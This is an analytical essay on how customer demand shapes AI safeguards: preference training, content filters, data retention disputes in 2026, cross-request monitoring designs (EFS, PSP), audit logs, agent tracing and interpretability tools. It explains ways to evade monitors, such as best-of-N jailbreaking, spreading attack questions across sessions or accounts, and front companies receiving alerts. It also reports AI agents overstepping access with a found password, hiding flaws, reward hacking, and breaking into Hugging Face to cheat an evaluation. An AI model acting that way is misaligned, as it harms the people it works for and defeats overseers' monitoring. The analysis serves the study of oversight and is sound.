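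Lambert says that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are no longer the industry's central focus. That matters for safety because a test of whether a program works gives no credit for declining to write a harmful one. A rubric could give that credit, but only if someone includes it. Customers pay for correct answers either way, so they have less reason to push for that criterion than they had to push for models that followed instructions.

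### Whether preference training makes models safe or agreeable

Critics argue that preference training teaches a model to win approval rather than to be safe. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the complaint that a model will do "whatever it has learned makes you hit the 'approve' button", including deceiving the user. People can only reward what they notice, so if a confident wrong answer looks better to a rater than an honest admission of doubt, training will favour the wrong answer. It can favour flattery for the same reason.

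InstructGPT's mistakes give the criticism some support. When researchers asked it why it was important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, some of which it attributed to experts. But GPT-3 also accepted the premise, so preference training did not create this failure. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. They think InstructGPT hedged on simple questions because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. The model seems to have learned to sound uncertain in general, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted.

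Commercial demand could make this worse. Ouyang and colleagues note that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

Christiano agrees that some behaviour looks fine but is bad, and that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He replies that RLHF doesn't stop anyone from finding or fixing deeper problems. Researchers can still train models without it, and can use it to create realistic examples of an AI misleading its overseers. He argues that without RLHF, companies would hide the same surface problems with cruder fixes. He also sees RLHF as a foundation for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments to help a person judge them.

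His reply is a better answer to the claim that preference training does harm than to the claim that customers are buying something other than safety. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts of this research that already work, because those bring benefits sooner, and to do less on speculative parts such as debate. So companies may adopt the basic techniques without developing the ones meant to build on them.

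### How advertisers created demand for content filters

InstructGPT could still produce offensive text after preference training, so OpenAI also promised its customers content filters to detect unsafe output. Online platforms had already had a similar experience with advertisers.

In March 2017, advertisers learned that YouTube was showing their ads next to extremist videos, and more than 250 of them joined a boycott, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. Google apologised within days. Its *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* promised to keep ads away from potentially objectionable content by default, let brands opt in to a broader range of content, and make it easier to exclude particular sites and channels. BloombergQuint's *YouTube's Better-Than-TV Pitch Undermined by Offensive Video* (2017) reported that Google would also use machine learning to flag suspect videos. Google told a conference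 that most of the advertisers had come back by December, according to Axios' *Google* (2017).

This is good evidence of demand, because the customers stopped paying and the safeguards followed within weeks. But customers don't always have so much power. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) examines a 2020 boycott in which activists recruited advertisers to press Facebook to act against hate speech. The boycott had less leverage than its supporters suggested, because Facebook had millions of advertisers and the largest 100 brought in less than a fifth of its revenue.

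Large advertisers and the platforms had meanwhile formed the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to agree on standards. Its 2020 framework set a "floor" of content that should never carry ads, and defined levels of risk for other sensitive content that each advertiser could choose from. LBBOnline's *WFA and platforms make major progress to address harmful content* (2020) reported that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had agreed to adopt the definitions.

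The standards reflected what worried advertisers. Hill found that GARM's governing documents left out the boycott's opposition to racism. GARM also judged platforms by how much harmful content appeared beside ads and how well they removed it, which gave platforms a reason to remove too much. For example, a platform could protect its rating by taking down sex education, even though GARM rated informative sexual content as low risk.

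Advertisers also found it hard to tell whether the filters worked. Google reports that YouTube's error rate under GARM's floor was below 1%, but many advertisers disliked letting platforms assess themselves. Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* found brands' ads on hateful web pages, including ads from brands that were paying for tools to prevent this. In August 2024, X sued over GARM, and two days later GARM's parent organisation shut it down. Between the lawsuit and the shutdown, according to Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM*, researchers found that many member brands were still buying ads below the floor.

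### How an AI content filter works

AI services now offer a very similar product. In 2022 OpenAI released a moderation endpoint, which scores text for several kinds of harm. Microsoft's Azure has filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In late 2023 Amazon previewed guardrails for Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several companies. The guardrails let a business filter content and name topics that the AI should avoid. The trade publication CIO Dive presented them as an answer to businesses' worries about adopting AI, and noted that easing those worries helps providers earn back what they have spent on infrastructure. In both cases the supplier was protecting businesses from embarrassment, though the resemblance to GARM's categories and risk levels doesn't prove that AI companies copied them.

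A typical filter scores each message in each category and blocks it if any score reaches a threshold, which the business deploying the filter usually chooses. The score may measure either how likely the text is to belong to the category or how severe it is. An obvious but mild insult, for example, would score high on likelihood and low on severity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a retailer's chatbot handles 100,000 messages a month, of which 99,000 are legitimate and 1,000 would lead to an offensive answer. Each offensive answer costs the retailer $10 in complaints and bad publicity, and does another $40 of harm to people who are not its customers. Each legitimate message that a content filter blocks costs the retailer $1 in lost sales.

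| Block messages scoring at least | Harmful messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Cost to the retailer | Cost including harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 99 | $5,099 | $25,099 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 990 | $2,990 | $10,990 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,970 | $3,970 | $7,970 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9,900 | $10,200 | $11,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks about three more legitimate messages for every extra harmful one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks 99 more legitimate messages for every extra harmful one, because the filter has already caught the obvious cases. Of the four thresholds, the retailer would choose 0.7, or 0.5 if it also had to pay for the harm to others.

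The best setting also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose a different business has the same costs, but only 10 harmful messages in 100,000. Without a filter, those messages cost it $100. A threshold of 0.9 would stop half of them, saving $50, but would also block about 100 legitimate messages, costing $100. The business does better with no filter. But if harm to others is also counted, the filter would prevent $250 of harm, which is more than the $100 cost of blocking legitimate messages.

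### Why the default can be no filter

Customer.io, which sells software for sending marketing messages, uses Google's Gemini models for tasks such as translating text and suggesting subject lines. Its announcement *Add guardrails to the content AI creates* says account administrators can filter four categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The settings run from "Off" to a strict level that blocks even low-scoring content. By default, Customer.io applies no filtering.

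A team writing subject lines for a shoe sale has little reason to expect hate speech, so it is probably more like the second business than the retailer. Gemini keeps whatever safety training it has had when the filter is off. But because the filter is off by default, it protects only customers who think to turn it on. The default suggests that Customer.io did not expect most customers to need it.

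YouTube did the opposite in 2017, making its default stricter and letting advertisers loosen it. One likely reason is that overblocking on YouTube mostly hurts someone other than the advertiser. When YouTube wrongly judges a video unsuitable, the advertiser can spend its money on another video, but the creator loses income. When an AI filter wrongly blocks a message, the business that chose the filter loses the answer it wanted and may annoy its own customer. Businesses will therefore tend to want stricter filters when overblocking hurts someone else than when it hurts them.

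### Which harms the filters leave

Content filters suit harms that are fairly common, visible in the text and embarrassing to the business. A hateful reply from a shop's chatbot is all three, and the shop would want to prevent it even if no law required it to.

Customers have less reason to want filters against rare but severe misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask polite technical questions and spread them over several conversations. Each question may look like a student's, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block many students. A typical business might never see such a request, and if it did, most of the harm would fall on strangers, so it has little reason to accept thousands of wrongly blocked messages. This is why some providers run their own classifiers against severe misuse instead of leaving the choice to deployers.

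A model with hidden aims would be even harder to catch with a content filter. If it deliberately left a security flaw in a customer's software, the code would score close to zero for hate, sexual content and violence. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't measure that kind of harm.

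## Case histories: data controls, audit logs and the 2026 dispute over retention

Some misuse of AI can be detected only by looking at many messages together, which requires storing them. But business customers have pressed AI providers to store as little as possible. These aims conflicted in June 2026, when Anthropic began storing data from business customers after promising them it wouldn't. Within three months, it had announced a way to look for attacks while the customers held the data themselves.

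### What business customers obtained

OpenAI's first promise was not to train its models on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. The promise has applied since 1 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. It doesn't depend on the customer's country, so local law probably explains little of it.

A provider can keep data without training on it. By default, OpenAI stores API prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse. Customers who want less data kept can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves nearly all their content out of those logs, or for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which also stops some features from saving answers. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

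Zero data retention (ZDR) covers less than its name suggests. It excludes features that need to store data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic's ZDR agreements make exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and the company keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it keeps no text. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI's promise not to review content applies to its personnel, and that its automated safety systems still process everything.

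Some customers also want their data to stay in a particular country or region. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since March 2026, so a business that spends $1 million a year on them would pay another $100,000. Few data controls have such a visible price. OpenAI presumably expects enough customers to pay it, though we can't tell from the price how many do.

Businesses also wanted access controls, which let an administrator decide who can use which tools and remove people who leave. Many wanted compliance exports, which copy AI conversations into the company's email archive so that its lawyers can search both. Anthropic promises on its *Claude Enterprise* sales page to meet the "data retention, access, and audit policies that typically block adoption". A sales page is poor evidence of how well a product works, but it is better evidence of what blocks adoption, because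 a seller has little reason to invent obstacles to its own sales.

Consumers got much less. The 2026 rule changed nothing for Anthropic's consumer plans because the company already kept those conversations, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI does not offer ZDR on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Consumers do care, since the people in Zou's survey put a high value on keeping human reviewers out of their chats. But they have less leverage, because a subscriber can only cancel, while a bank can refuse to sign a contract worth millions until the terms change.

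### Why they wanted them

Much of this demand began with promises businesses had made to other people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another supplier hold its data has to tell all its customers about the new supplier, update their contracts and apply its internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. Other rules limit who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A law firm may be comfortable letting software scan a client's file but unable to let someone at an AI company open it.

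Stored conversations can also end up in court. The New York Times's copyright lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, as the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes. A company that has used a chatbot to discuss a planned merger would prefer that the provider not keep the conversation.

How much of the demand comes from law is harder to tell. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, covers personal data, not business secrets as such, and it allows a company to pass personal data to a supplier under a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's newest models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to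 keep zero data retention* more cautiously describes storage by the provider as "awkward to sign off". Some firms that said they couldn't accept retention may have meant that accepting it would take months of legal work.

ZDR protects customers and their clients from leaks, lawsuits and snooping by the provider's employees. None of these worries is about what AI might do to the public, and the same deletion also protects attackers who sign up as customers or steal a customer's password.

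### What an audit log records

A typical entry in an AI audit log gives the time, the person or AI agent responsible, the action and the file or system involved. Some logs also include the text of prompts and answers. Traces usually give more detail about how an application reached its answer, because developers use them mainly to fix the application.

Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices with payments. The log shows that the agent opened the invoice folder at 9:02, was denied access to the payroll database at 9:10, and got in at 9:11 with a password it had found in an old email. The bank may have bought the log so that examiners could check who had looked at employees' records. The same three entries show that the agent went beyond its instructions, even if no single prompt or answer contains anything offensive or dangerous.

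Auditors may sample the log once a year and lawyers may search it after a complaint, but by then it is too late to stop the agent. Security teams can react sooner, because many feed their logs into security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers records from across the company and raises an alert when they match a suspicious pattern. They already use it to catch employees who, for example, download the whole client list a week before resigning. Anthropic found that its business customers had "long applied monitoring for insider risk" and wanted help extending it to AI agents.

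So these customers objected to the provider holding the data and its staff reading it, not to monitoring itself. A bank can keep its own complete record of every conversation while requiring its AI provider to delete them all. Zero data retention (ZDR) conflicts with audit logging only when the provider is supposed to do both.

Audit logs can also record what the provider does. When Anthropic introduced its retention rule, it promised to keep a log, which reviewers could not alter, of every time an employee opened a customer's conversation. Anthropic offers access logs of this kind to eligible customers.

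### What deletion hides

Under ordinary ZDR, automated systems can check requests only one at a time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what this misses. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a student or an engineer, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack.

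An example with invented numbers shows how much the combination can matter. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each of the three questions is 20 times as common among attackers as among other users. The chance that a user is an attacker is then about 0.2% after one of the questions, 4% after two and 44% after all three. A system that keeps no record of earlier questions would put the chance at about 0.2% each time.

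This calculation wrongly treats the questions as independent. A bank's security engineer might ask all three in one morning, so the true chance after three questions would be lower. Keeping the messages lets a reviewer see the pattern, but someone who knows the engineer's job may still have to judge whether the pattern is innocent.

Repetition causes a similar problem. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Even a filter that stops 99.5% of individual requests is vulnerable to this. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of at least one success. A provider that can see the first hundred attempts can suspend the account before the attacker sends the other four hundred.

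Real attacks also stretch over time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A defence without memory is at a disadvantage against a system like this.

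### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class. These include Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones, whether they bought from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

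Anthropic put limits on the rule. By default, none of its employees could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system had flagged it for potential harm. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. It also said the purpose was not to train on customers' data.

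In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the decision would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over many requests. The rule had already been in force for two months, so the statement was only partly a forecast. It is still unusually direct evidence about motive, because companies rarely say in writing that they expect a safeguard to lose them sales.

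OpenAI did not follow Anthropic on retention. On 19 August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal read the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

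Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, which is too short a time to have designed it in response. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry security group had spent months working with the company on who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. The group includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in total. OpenAI's preview might still have affected when Anthropic announced EFS, or what it offered customers in the meantime.

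Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR, which let them use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September, and EFS reached public beta in late November. For up to twelve weeks, Anthropic let some customers use very capable models without the monitoring that it had called essential in August. These were probably among its least suspicious customers, so the added risk may have been small. But the concession shows how much pressure the company was under, and it is among the clearest evidence in this market that customers can change a safeguard.

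The 30-day rule still applies to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) that haven't been told they qualify for the exception, so CX Today's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement isn't quite right.

### One attack under each design

Suppose an attacker steals a bank employee's login. On Monday the attacker asks the AI about a weakness in the bank's remote-access software, on Wednesday about staying connected without being noticed, and on Friday about which security tools would detect the connection. The table compares how four arrangements would handle these questions. The last column assumes the bank has turned on all of EFS's options.

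| | ZDR with single-request checks | Anthropic's 30-day retention | PSP with ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the questions sit | Nowhere after processing | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the bank's own storage | In the bank's own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | No one needs them | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless the bank adds its own | The bank, if it uses its own keys; OpenAI's key alone is not enough | The bank |
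| What the automated monitor reads | One question at a time | Up to 30 days of questions and answers | Flagged exchanges and a sample of others | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who receives an alert | The provider, about single requests | Anthropic | The bank in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity | The bank |
| Who can act on it | The provider | Anthropic, after a reviewer has looked | The bank, and OpenAI without seeing the text | The bank |

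If Anthropic's system checks each request separately, the attacker probably gets through the week without raising an alert. With 30-day retention, the system can connect Monday's question with Friday's. A reviewer could then read all three questions, but might not know whether testing the bank's security is this employee's job.

According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, under PSP the system stores an exchange when a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must leave it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where it is. If Monday's question looks harmless and the sample misses it, the system can't connect it with Friday's. If the system had a 40% chance of storing each question, for example, it would hold all three only about 6% of the time. OpenAI could improve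 those odds by storing messages on weaker suspicion, and the classifiers may already be much more sensitive than in this example.

When PSP finds the pattern, the bank gets the full alert. OpenAI learns roughly that serious suspicious activity of a certain type has occurred, and can decide whether to act against the account. Its staff still cannot read the questions. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose to share the relevant messages.

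Anthropic describes EFS as analysing a rolling window of traffic and does not mention sampling, so EFS may be more likely to still have Monday's question. Its monitor looks for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. Pogorelec reports that the bank's security team can collect the case from its own storage or send it to the SIEM software it already uses. The team can then look up the conversations, phone the employee and change the password.

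This is a good outcome, arguably better than Anthropic's original design would have produced. The bank is the victim, knows its own staff, and has strong reason to act quickly.

A bank that holds its own encryption keys can stop the provider's employees from reading its stored messages, but the automated monitor still has to read them to find anything. Customers who used to trust the provider's promise to delete their data are therefore now trusting its software. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's service, the cloud company operates EFS and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the cloud company is also the data processor there, the party that legally handles the data for the customer. Anthropic may see very little of what happens on those services.

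### When the customer is the wrong reviewer

If a group planning cyberattacks sets up a software company, pays its bills and gets the same terms as the bank, EFS sends the alert to that group. The alert might help the attackers by revealing which behaviour the monitor detects.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company gets a copy of the alert. Its ordinary ZDR agreements let it keep classifier results to enforce its usage policy, so it may be able to cut off a dangerous customer. But without reading the conversations, it would be acting on much weaker evidence. PSP is stronger on paper, because OpenAI always receives the category and severity and can act on them. Both companies also limit eligibility, and screening customers beforehand may do more against a front company than any alert.

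OpenAI's terms also allow it, in serious cases, to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, and no one reviews it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. This is close to the arrangement Anthropic's customers rejected, except that it applies to named customers instead of everyone. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a customer who is misusing the models time to stop or move elsewhere.

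Honest customers may also investigate alerts badly. A large bank has a security team that works around the clock, but a 40-person software firm might send the alerts to an engineer who has never investigated an intrusion. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. He was discussing PSP, but the point applies at least as well to EFS, where the provider's staff need not review anything.

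Even a skilled team may not find it worthwhile to check alerts when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose each alert takes $200 of staff time to check and one in 50 is real, so finding a real case costs $10,000. If such a case would cost the company $100,000, checking saves money. But if the company's AI agent is breaking into a stranger's computers, the damage might be $1 million for the stranger and only $5,000 for the company. The company then saves money by ignoring the alerts. The same externality leads businesses to choose loose content filters.

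Dividing the data among customers could also hide a pattern. An attacker who has stolen logins from three companies might ask one question through each. Both providers say their systems can connect activity across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. If it doesn't, each company would hold a third of the evidence and have no reason to share it with the other two.

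Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers, and its staff can't open the conversations to see which alerts were false. Unless customers volunteer that information, Anthropic will find it harder to improve the monitor. This is a direct result of what customers asked for, and it affects people who were not part of the negotiation.

Still, Anthropic's original June rule could not realistically have covered everyone. Customers could have stayed on older models or moved to a provider that asked for less, and the rule would not have monitored their activity there. EFS and PSP make cross-request monitoring acceptable to at least some of these companies. It helps that Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and says that it doesn't change the model's behaviour or rate limits. The customer pays only for cloud storage and for moving data in and out of it. But EFS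 is optional and its public beta is recent, so it counts so far only as a safeguard that a provider offers. It is also unclear whether customers read the alerts.

### What outsiders have tested

Nearly everything known about how EFS and PSP work comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic's announcement quotes many approving customers, including one who welcomes logs in "a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". These statements are good evidence that large companies like the arrangement, but no evidence that it catches attackers. Most of the customers also wrote before they could have used it for long.

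OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web noted that until it appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that PSP could trace patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the messages. OpenAI has since issued a paper, and its API documentation refers customers to an appendix for details on Private Retention. Such a paper can help an expert judge whether the design is sound, though even a sound design can miss most attacks.

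Some design problems remain open. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses technologies such as confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a computer processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a distant machine is running. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because a customer may have checked one version of the monitor, but the provider will need to change it whenever attackers find a way around it.

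Outside tests of zero data retention (ZDR) have had discouraging results. The security company Dragos spent months sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique secret such as a web link or a password-like key for Amazon's cloud. Because each secret appeared in only one request, any later use of it showed which route had leaked. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found that attackers had breached at least three AI providers without the providers' knowledge. One AI lab had extracted the secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for ZDR.

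McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for removing secrets from prompts, so he has an interest in concluding that ZDR is not enough. But his explanation is plausible. Some services send each request to the cheapest seller, and the request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. A ZDR setting binds only the first of them. This criticism applies less to a bank that has a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic than to a start-up that buys through a marketplace.

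A similar test could measure how well the new monitors work. With the customer's permission, an outside team would stage attacks spread over many requests and count how many attacks and how many innocent employees set off alerts. Neither company's announcement gives either figure.

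## Case histories: debugging, testing and containment tools

Many developers recorded conversations with AI models in detail to find out why their software had gone wrong, while their employers were pressing AI providers to delete the same conversations.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users. Among respondents with deployed agents, 80% had built them to raise productivity and 12% to reduce risk. Asked for their top development priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. A tool sold for reliability is therefore likely to attract more buyers than one sold for governance, even if the two do much the same thing.

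### Following one failed run

Suppose an online shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and uses an AI agent to handle them. On 20 April, a customer asks to return a kettle bought on 3 April. The agent refuses, saying the 30 days are over. The customer complains, and a developer opens the agent's trace.

| Step | Type | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | The customer's message | A decision to look up the order |
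| 2 | Tool call | The order number | "Kettle, purchased 03/04/2026" |
| 3 | Tool call | A search for the refund policy | "Refunds within 30 days of purchase" |
| 4 | Model call | The message, the order and the policy | "Purchased 4 March, 47 days ago. Not eligible." |
| 5 | Model call | The decision from step 4 | A polite refusal |

The model misreads 3 April as 4 March in step 4, but the cause is in step 2, where the order database writes dates in a format that British and American readers interpret differently. The developer changes the tool to spell out the month. Without the trace, the developer would have seen only the refusal and might have told the agent to be more generous, which would have cost the shop money and left the date error unfixed.

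This kind of fault is hard to find by trial and error. The agent can't misread the date of an order from 25 March, because there is no 25th month, so a developer who tried the same request with that order would get the right answer. Langfuse (2024), which sells tracing tools, points out that two runs with the same user input can diverge because the model also received different documents, instructions or memories. A useful trace records those too. If one agent delegates work to others, the trace nests their steps under that agent, so the developer can see which step introduced the mistake.

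Like the bank's audit log, the trace would also show if the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

### Tests that run after every change

After fixing the date, the developer can save the kettle order as a test, which passes if the agent grants the refund when given the same order and date. The team collects such tests in a test suite and reruns it whenever it changes the agent's instructions, tools or model. Otherwise, a new instruction to watch for fraud might make the agent refuse the refund again, and the team wouldn't find out until a customer complained.

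Replacing the model is especially risky. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent if developers tailored its instructions to the old one. For this reason, some teams keep old models running alongside new ones.

An AI agent can give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once proves little. If the agent mishandles a case one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time. Ten runs have about a 65% chance of revealing it, and twenty have about an 88% chance.

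Somebody also has to decide what counts as a pass. A simple program can check whether the agent issued a refund, but judging whether it answered a complaint tactfully takes a person or another AI model. Coding agents are among the easiest to test, because a program can check whether their code compiles and does what it should. Pan and colleagues describe a much harder case, an AI agent used in insurance whose developers learn about some errors only from financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

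### How many developers use them

The highest adoption figures come from *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells LangSmith, a product for tracing and testing agents. The survey received 1,340 responses over two weeks in November and December 2025. About 89% of respondents' organisations had observability, meaning some way to see what a running agent is doing, and 62% had traces detailed enough to inspect individual steps. Only 52% ran agents against test sets, and 37% evaluated them during real use. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had observability, but 23% did no evaluation.

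People who answer a tracing company's survey probably use tracing more than most developers do. But the practice doesn't seem to be confined to companies with large compliance departments. About half of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. Even if every respondent without observability worked at one of these companies, more than three-quarters of the respondents there would still have it.

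Pan and colleagues, who are mostly academics, found less testing. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, though only 31 respondents answered that question. The sample came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so it may not be typical either.

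Neither survey gives a reliable figure for the whole industry, and both date from 2025. But LangChain's survey makes it fairly clear that more teams monitor their agents than test them. One likely reason is that recording a run takes little more than installing a tool, while a test requires someone to work out the right answer. Pan and colleagues report that in regulated fields this can take months of collecting and labelling data.

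### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

Developers had already used an earlier set of transparency tools for their own purposes. Before AI agents, many businesses used machine learning models for single predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Researchers developed ways to explain these predictions, partly so that the people affected could understand them. The most common method scores how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to the prediction.

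Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations to find out who used explanations of machine learning models. The users were mostly engineers, who checked and debugged models before release. One company had trained a system to detect when drivers raised their cheeks. Its engineers discovered that the system was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile, and could then try to correct it.

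Drivers never saw these explanations. Other organisations wanted to inform the people affected but had technical problems. One insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their price, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out unusual drivers. Some organisations also worried that explanations would reveal private data or make a misleading correlation look like a cause.

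Companies probably also had more incentive to explain a model's mistakes to engineers, who could then improve the product, than to rejected borrowers, who could then complain. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible practice, so other companies may have explained even less to the public.

The later study by Pan and colleagues describes a wider group of people checking AI agents, including subject experts and users, but their job is still quality control, verifying that the agent's answer is correct. The patients waiting for an insurance decision take part only in that a delay may alert the developers to a mistake.

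### Interpretability as a product

A trace shows a model's inputs and outputs, but not what happened inside the model. Interpretability is the study of those internal workings, and some companies now sell tools for it. The best known is Goodfire, which raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Its main product, Silico, is a workspace for finding out why a model behaves as it does and changing that behavior. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire invites customers to "understand and debug" their models, which is also why customers buy tracing tools.

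Rakuten, a Japanese technology company and Goodfire customer, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system in which a small language model reads each message. The model's internal activity at each word forms a long list of numbers, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder converts into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. A simple classifier, called a probe, then uses the active features to detect words that are part of someone's personal data. Goodfire trained the probe on invented messages to avoid using real customers' details.

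The probe scored 96% on a combined measure of missed items and false alarms. When Goodfire instead asked the same small model to find the personal data, it scored 51%. Larger models did about as well as the probe but cost between 10 and 500 times as much. Rakuten deployed the probe.

However, Goodfire also tested a conventional classifier built on an even smaller model. The classifier found as many items exactly, and more if partial matches counted. Goodfire's argument for probes is that customers can add new ones cheaply without retraining anything. Rakuten's purchase therefore shows that interpretability can compete as a cheap filter, but not that Rakuten was willing to pay extra to understand its model. Sparse autoencoders have also sometimes done worse than simpler probes at detecting things like harmful intent, a problem Goodfire's staff discussed on the Latent Space podcast.

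A second benefit Goodfire sells is fewer made-up facts, which customers already want. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that using interpretability to guide training reduced these by 58% in one model. This might reduce safety, because a model trained to satisfy a probe could learn to fool it instead of telling the truth, making the probe less useful for monitoring. Two of the company's leaders discuss such concerns in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

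The same methods can detect behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. A model might alter a test instead of fixing the program, for example. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the company found a clear internal signal of this behaviour and built probes that detect it in real time. The customer's interest overlaps with the public's here, since a business doesn't want to pay for faked work. The paper opens with a more serious example from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

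While OpenAI's staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches, its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Exploring an acquisition is weaker evidence of demand than completing one, but the timing suggests that companies value understanding their models more after those models cause trouble.

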